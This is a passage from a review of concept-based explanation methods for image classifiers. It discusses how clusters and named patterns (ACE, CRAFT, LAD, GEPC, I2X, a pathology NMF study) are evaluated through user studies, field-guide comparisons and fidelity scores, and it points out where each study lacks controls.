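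The clusters in a picture can also help explain how the network came to use them. In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduce I2X, a method that follows clusters across copies of a network saved at different points in its training.

They cluster the positions of the finished network's feature map, with 32 clusters for handwritten digits and 128 for CIFAR-10. For each saved copy of the network, they make a heatmap of every picture and average its values over the positions in each cluster, which they call the cluster's intensity. They then group pictures whose class probabilities changed in similar ways between two copies, and fit a linear model relating changes in intensity to changes in probability.

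The network first learned to tell 7 from 2 and 6. One useful cluster showed the corner at the centre right, which most 7s have and few 2s do. Telling 7 from 1 and 9 took longer, because those digits share more clusters with 7. When Li and colleagues retrained the network with the pictures in a different order, it began with a different cluster, a dot at the top centre. The second network also confused 7s with 2s more often. I2X traced this to a cluster that counted sometimes for 7 and sometimes for 2 during training.

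This kind of explanation is only a correlation, so Li and colleagues tested it by training the second network a little further without the pictures that contained the unreliable cluster. After one pass through the data, the network confused 2 and 7 an average of 9.8 times, compared with 14.8 when they kept all the pictures. A second pass, this time with all the pictures, reduced the average to 8.4. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a similar procedure reduced the confusions from 261 to 239, but individual runs typically varied by more than that.

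These tests give the digit explanation some support. But the improvement might come from changing the mix of digits rather than from removing that cluster, so removing the same number of randomly chosen 2s and 7s would have been a useful control. Li and colleagues also report no fidelity score for their linear model, so it is unclear how much of the change in the network's predictions the linear model accounts for.

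I2X takes its clusters from the finished network, even when it applies them to a copy saved early in training. Two strokes that the finished network represents alike may have been far apart in the early copy's latent space, so a cluster may group image regions that the network had not yet learned to treat alike. Clustering each saved copy separately would reveal this, but the analyst would then have to match the clusters across copies.

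## What people see in clusters that have no names

People see a cluster as a row of unlabeled sub-images and have to work out what the sub-images have in common. Researchers have tested how well people do this mainly by asking them whether the members of a cluster seem to belong together, and by checking whether seeing the clusters helps them predict what the network will do.

### Do the clusters look coherent?

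Ghorbani and colleagues ran two studies of ACE's clusters, with 30 participants in each. In the first, participants saw six images at a time and had to find the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts.

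With 450 answers of each kind, that is roughly 3 mistakes against 12. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the difference is weak evidence of which groups are better. ACE's clusters also had an advantage because trimming makes them look more uniform, while someone who labels wheels by hand includes wheels of every kind.

The task is harder when the odd image resembles the others. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with crops that all came from one class, and even machine-learning experts missed the odd one about 30% of the time. Ghorbani and colleagues don't say whether their odd images came from the same class as the rest, so we can't conclude from these results that ACE's clusters are more coherent than CRAFT's patterns.

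In the second study, participants chose the more meaningful of two sets of four segments. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was random segments from pictures of the same class. Participants chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption in the paper gives 55%), and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

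The participants saw each segment with the photograph it came from, whereas the network received only the segment. Some of the participants' agreement may therefore come from surroundings that the clustering didn't use. Someone who sees a patch of dark rubber beside a photograph of the whole motorbike will probably write "wheel", but might not recognize the patch by itself.

These studies show that ACE's clusters look coherent and that people often describe them similarly. They don't test whether people come to understand the network, because neither task involves its predictions. Even an untrained network might produce clusters that pass these tests. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, the patterns mostly reflected colour. People could easily spot one brown crop in a row of blue ones, but that wouldn't show how a trained network recognizes a class.

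### Can people predict what the network will do?

Fel and colleagues used a stricter test, from an earlier benchmark by Colin, Fel and others. Online participants looked at five pictures, each with the network's prediction and an explanation. They then predicted the network's output for seven new pictures shown without explanations, though they could look back at the earlier examples. Each participant did this three times and saw only one kind of explanation.

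The score, called utility, is

utility = (average accuracy of people who saw explanations) / (average accuracy of people who saw only pictures and predictions).

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. The benchmark has three scenarios. One, with huskies and wolves, tests whether people can spot a bias in the network. Another uses images of leaves from fossil-plant research that are hard for an untrained person to tell apart. The third, with red foxes and kit foxes, tests whether people can understand complicated failures.

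| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, patterns only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, patterns with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best of six ordinary heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's full explanations predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people who saw no explanation. This gain is much better evidence of understanding than an odd-one-out score, because people who have misread a pattern will usually make worse predictions about new pictures.

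CRAFT's full explanations include heatmaps, so it is fairer to compare ACE with the version of CRAFT that shows only patterns. That version still did better than ACE in all three scenarios, but in the first two it was only about as useful as the best ordinary heatmap. People seem to benefit from seeing both what a pattern looks like and where it is.

Fel and colleagues report significant improvements in two of the three scenarios. For the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no explanations. No method they list beat that baseline. Perhaps the most important patterns for the two kinds of fox were too similar. If so, a contrast between the two classes might be more useful, but the benchmark did not include one.

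The groups were fairly small, with 22 to 32 people for each version of CRAFT and ACE. Fel and colleagues list participants only for these groups, so the figures for people without explanations apparently come from the earlier benchmark. Differences between the two sets of participants could therefore explain part of the result, but probably not the 32-point gain with huskies and wolves.

### Comparison with a field guide

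Researchers can compare the patterns with features that experts already use, instead of asking participants. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, did this for five bird species, two waxwings and three sparrows. They chose two to four distinguishing features per species from an online guide by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, then outlined every visible example of those features by hand in 300 photographs.

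Kondapaneni and colleagues cluster heatmaps rather than sub-images. A ResNet-34 gives about 8,000 heatmaps for one picture, one for each unit. They keep the heatmaps of the 300 most relevant units and use NMF to condense them into ten. To compare the ten maps across pictures, they describe each by its similarity to the maps of the individual units. Two maps that show a white wing patch can then match even if the birds face in different directions. DBSCAN groups the maps into clusters for each species.

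One or two clusters per species matched the features from the guide well. They showed, for example, the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing and the black head stripes of the white-throated sparrow. Some other clusters showed features that Kondapaneni and colleagues had not outlined but later found in the guide, such as the two white bars on the white-throated sparrow's wings and cedar waxwings perched on the tips of thin branches, which the guide describes as a feeding habit.

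Both features were in the guide, so the clusters show that the hand-made outlines were incomplete, not that the network had discovered something unknown to birdwatchers. An experienced birdwatcher may treat the branches as a useful clue, but a network that relies on them could fail when a waxwing sits on a fence. Kondapaneni and colleagues also looked at the clusters before searching the guide, which gave them some freedom to find a description that fitted.

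To measure how well a heatmap matches a feature, they used intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the heatmap region and the outline) / (pixels in either).

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, but a network may divide up a bird differently from the guide, which lowers the score even when it uses the right pixels. For example, if the guide treats two white stripes of 100 pixels each as one feature, a map that covers exactly one stripe has an IoU of only 100/200 = 0.5. The Bohemian waxwing's two stripes did appear in separate maps. The white-crowned sparrow's orange beak and striped crown, which the guide treats as separate features, appeared together in one map.

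The white feathers under the cedar waxwing's tail scored poorly with every method, so the network may not detect them. A good match with the guide suggests that a cluster will make sense to a birdwatcher, but a cluster that matches poorly may still represent the network accurately.

### Should a cluster have a name?

Clustering that doesn't start from named concepts can find patterns that nobody has a word for. For example, one cluster could contain twenty sub-images that all show a particular mixture of gloss and shadow on wet tarmac.

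The objection is that people name the clusters anyway, and the name may be wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues' participants, for example, split between "person" and "face" for the same cluster. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's patterns are hard to label and could encourage confirmation bias, seeing what one already expects.

An analyst can reduce this problem by treating each name as a prediction. For example, a photo of a person from behind should fall into a cluster that represents people, but not into one that represents faces. The analyst can learn more from a few new pictures chosen to distinguish between the two names than from another look at the cluster's best examples.

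Fel and colleagues also generate artificial images of their patterns. For a pattern w, they adjust an image x to maximize

(g(x) · w) × cos(g(x), w) − R(x),

where g(x) is the image's latent representation, cos is the cosine similarity and R penalizes images that look unnatural. The first factor rewards a strong response and the second rewards a response made up mostly of this pattern. The photographs in a cluster may share a background that has nothing to do with the pattern, and an artificial image can help to reveal this if the background is missing from it. People still have to interpret the artificial image, though, so it doesn't remove the need for a name.

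A compromise is to find the patterns and then name them automatically. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their captions close together in one latent space. It used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in CLIP's picture representations, then gave each pattern the nearest of 20,000 common English words.

They also asked people whether the images that best matched a pattern had something recognizable in common and, if so, whether the name fitted. The patterns made more sense to people than single CLIP units did. The weaker the match between a pattern and its word, the less sense the pattern made, so an analyst can take a weak match as a sign that the pattern may be hard to interpret, with or without that name.

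But this way of naming depends on CLIP's shared space for pictures and text. An ordinary classifier has no text in its latent space, so there is no nearest word to look up.

### Building the names in

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, take the opposite course and choose the names first. They object that an unnamed pattern may appear on the body of a guitar in one picture and on the fretboard in another, which leaves the reader unsure what "factor 1" means. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), has five steps:

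1. A language model proposes 25 phrases of two or three words for a class, such as "pointy ears" or "green eyes" for cats.
2. Filters remove vague phrases, near-duplicates and most phrases that repeat the class name. They favour phrases that CLIP matches well with pictures of the class.
3. LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on a picture and uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches each phrase. The circle makes CLIP's answer depend more on that position. The result is a map for every phrase.
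4. LAD treats these maps as the amounts of each pattern and finds the patterns that best account for the classifier's activations at the same positions.
5. For a new picture, LAD keeps the patterns fixed and finds the amounts from the classifier's activations, as CRAFT does.

Ordinary NMF looks for both the amounts U and the patterns W. LAD replaces U with the table of CLIP maps, S, and solves

minimize ½‖A − SWᵀ‖² subject to W ≥ 0,

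where A has one row of activations for each position. The classifier itself doesn't change. The problem is also easier to solve than NMF, because only one table is unknown.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. The table compares its insertion and deletion test scores with those of other methods. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
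| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| *FACE* | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD without the language maps | 0.942 | 0.507 |

LAD had the best insertion score and *FACE* had the best deletion score, so LAD could add names without a large loss of fidelity. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell to 0.507. They conclude that the language maps label the patterns and also change which ones the method finds.

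The comparison shows that fixing the amounts helps, but not that it helps because of what the phrases mean. Any fixed maps that follow the outlines of objects might help too. A useful control would be to pair the cat pictures with phrases about guitars. If the scores stayed high, they would not be evidence that the names were right.

The final maps raise a similar doubt. Akash and colleagues show that the amounts change considerably once LAD calculates them from the classifier's activations, and they take this as a sign that the classifier determines which concepts remain. That may be true, but the further a map moves from the one CLIP made for "pointy ears", the less reason we have to think it still shows pointy ears. They did not ask people to check whether the names fitted the highlighted areas.

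LAD's own examples show that naming can go wrong. On photographs of skin lesions, the named areas lay mostly on the border and the surrounding skin rather than in the interior, where much of the diagnostic detail is. LAD's deletion score there was only 0.418, though it still beat the two methods it was compared with. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The filters had let through "cold blooded" even though no area of a picture can show it.

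A fixed vocabulary also excludes anything the language model doesn't list. For example, the network that learned to recognize defective metal castings did so partly from a yellow line left by one of the moulds. A language model asked to describe defective castings would probably list cracks and holes, not a yellow line.

LAD could then give the line the wrong name. Suppose one activation responds only to the yellow line and has the values 2, 2 and 0 at three positions. If the phrase "rough edge" happens to have a map of 1, 1 and 0, LAD can reproduce the activation perfectly by giving "rough edge" a weight of 2. The explanation would then contain "rough edge", and the mistake would not be visible from the fit. Clusters of sub-images would show the yellow line itself, though an expert might still have to explain where it came from.

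More phrases help only up to a point. The deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 phrases to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, but using 100 phrases raised it only to 0.956 and gave readers a longer list to get through.

### Borrowing names from labelled parts

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, take part names from pictures where people have marked an object's parts. For birds and cars, they labelled 15% of the pictures in each class. Their system, GEPC, transfers the labels to other pictures where the object has a similar appearance and pose.

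GEPC cuts a new picture into SLIC segments and matches the centre of each one to a point in the labelled picture. The match depends on activations from several layers of a network and on whether neighbouring matches shift in a consistent direction. If the centre matches a point on a beak, the segment gets the label "beak". In a test on 158 ImageNet classes with known parts, 84.28% of the transferred labels were correct on average.

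GEPC then looks for small sets of segments that are enough for the network to recognize the picture. When everything outside a set is blurred, the network's score must be at least 90% of the original, and no smaller set within it may meet that threshold. Replacing the segments with their labels gives a rule such as "head, wing and beak". A picture can have several such rules.

To summarize a class, GEPC first picks the rule that covers the most pictures, then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most pictures not yet covered. Suppose "head and wing" covers pictures 1 to 6, "beak" covers 5 to 8, and "tail" covers 8 to 10. GEPC picks "head and wing" first. "Tail" then covers three of the four remaining pictures and "beak" only two, so GEPC picks "tail" second and "beak" last.

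The rules are easy to read but leave out a lot. A reader can't tell from "beak" whether the network responds to the beak's colour, curve or length. Rathore and Tadepalli note that one explanation may hold for several classes, and "head, wing and beak" could fit almost any bird. A rule with more labels is also more likely to contain a wrong one. If each of three labels has an 84% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 60% of the time.

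Background is a bigger problem, because the bird labels put everything that isn't part of the bird into a single "background" category. Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about position, such as "head above body", but removed any that mentioned the background because they considered those rules uninformative. The remaining rules covered a smaller share of the pictures. The pictures left out may be the ones an analyst most needs to see, because they may show where the network relies on the background, for example by recognizing a seabird from the water behind it.

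### A pathologist looks at the clusters

Specialists may see more in an unnamed cluster than other people do. In *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*, Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) applied NMF to a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope images of tissue. They divided each slide into overlapping tiles, recorded the activations at every position of the last convolutional layer and assigned each position to its strongest pattern. This produced a coloured map of the whole slide, although the network had learned only to decide whether a tile contained cancer.

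A pathologist looked at maps with six clusters and described the pattern each cluster showed. Bajger and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict the network's output from the total amount of each pattern in a tile. A positive weight means more of the pattern makes a prediction of cancer more likely.

| Cluster | Pathologist's description, shortened | Weight |
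|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bundles of fibres with a few long nuclei | −0.013 |
| 2 | Chains of densely packed nuclei | 0.240 |
| 3 | Like cluster 1, with sparser tissue | −0.068 |
| 4 | Small round holes and their surroundings | 0.462 |
| 5 | Like cluster 2 | 0.368 |
| 6 | Edges of the tissue | −0.244 |

The weights fit the descriptions. Cluster 4, for example, had the largest positive weight and responded strongly to the very small openings that the pathologist associated with carcinoma. The regression agreed with the network on 98.4% of 10,000 tiles. About 84% of the tiles were negative, so always answering "no cancer" would have scored far lower.

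Cluster 2 shows why a single name can mislead. It marked cancerous areas in slides with a tumour, but normal epithelium, the tissue that lines the glands, in slides without one. Someone who saw only slides with tumours might have called it "cancer", but the pathologist's longer description covers both cases.

The high agreement supports the claim that the clusters retain most of the information behind the network's predictions. The medical descriptions have weaker support because they come from one pathologist. Bajger and colleagues don't report whether a second pathologist would describe the clusters the same way, or whether the first saw the weights beforehand. The maps also covered all 87 slides in the collection, apparently including the 24 used to make the clusters, and the network was trained on data from a single hospital.

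Bajger and colleagues expect such maps to increase doctors' confidence in the network and speed its adoption, but they did not measure confidence or test whether the maps improve diagnosis. More confidence would be useful only if the maps also helped doctors notice when the network was wrong. To test that, researchers could show pathologists correct and incorrect predictions, with and without the maps, and compare how many errors they catch.

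Cluster 6 would be a good place to look for such errors. The edge of the tissue is evidence against cancer in the regression, perhaps only because tiles at the edge contain less tissue. But if the network itself uses an edge as a sign of healthy tissue, it may miss tumours there. Comparing its accuracy on tumours near the edge and farther inside would show whether this happens.
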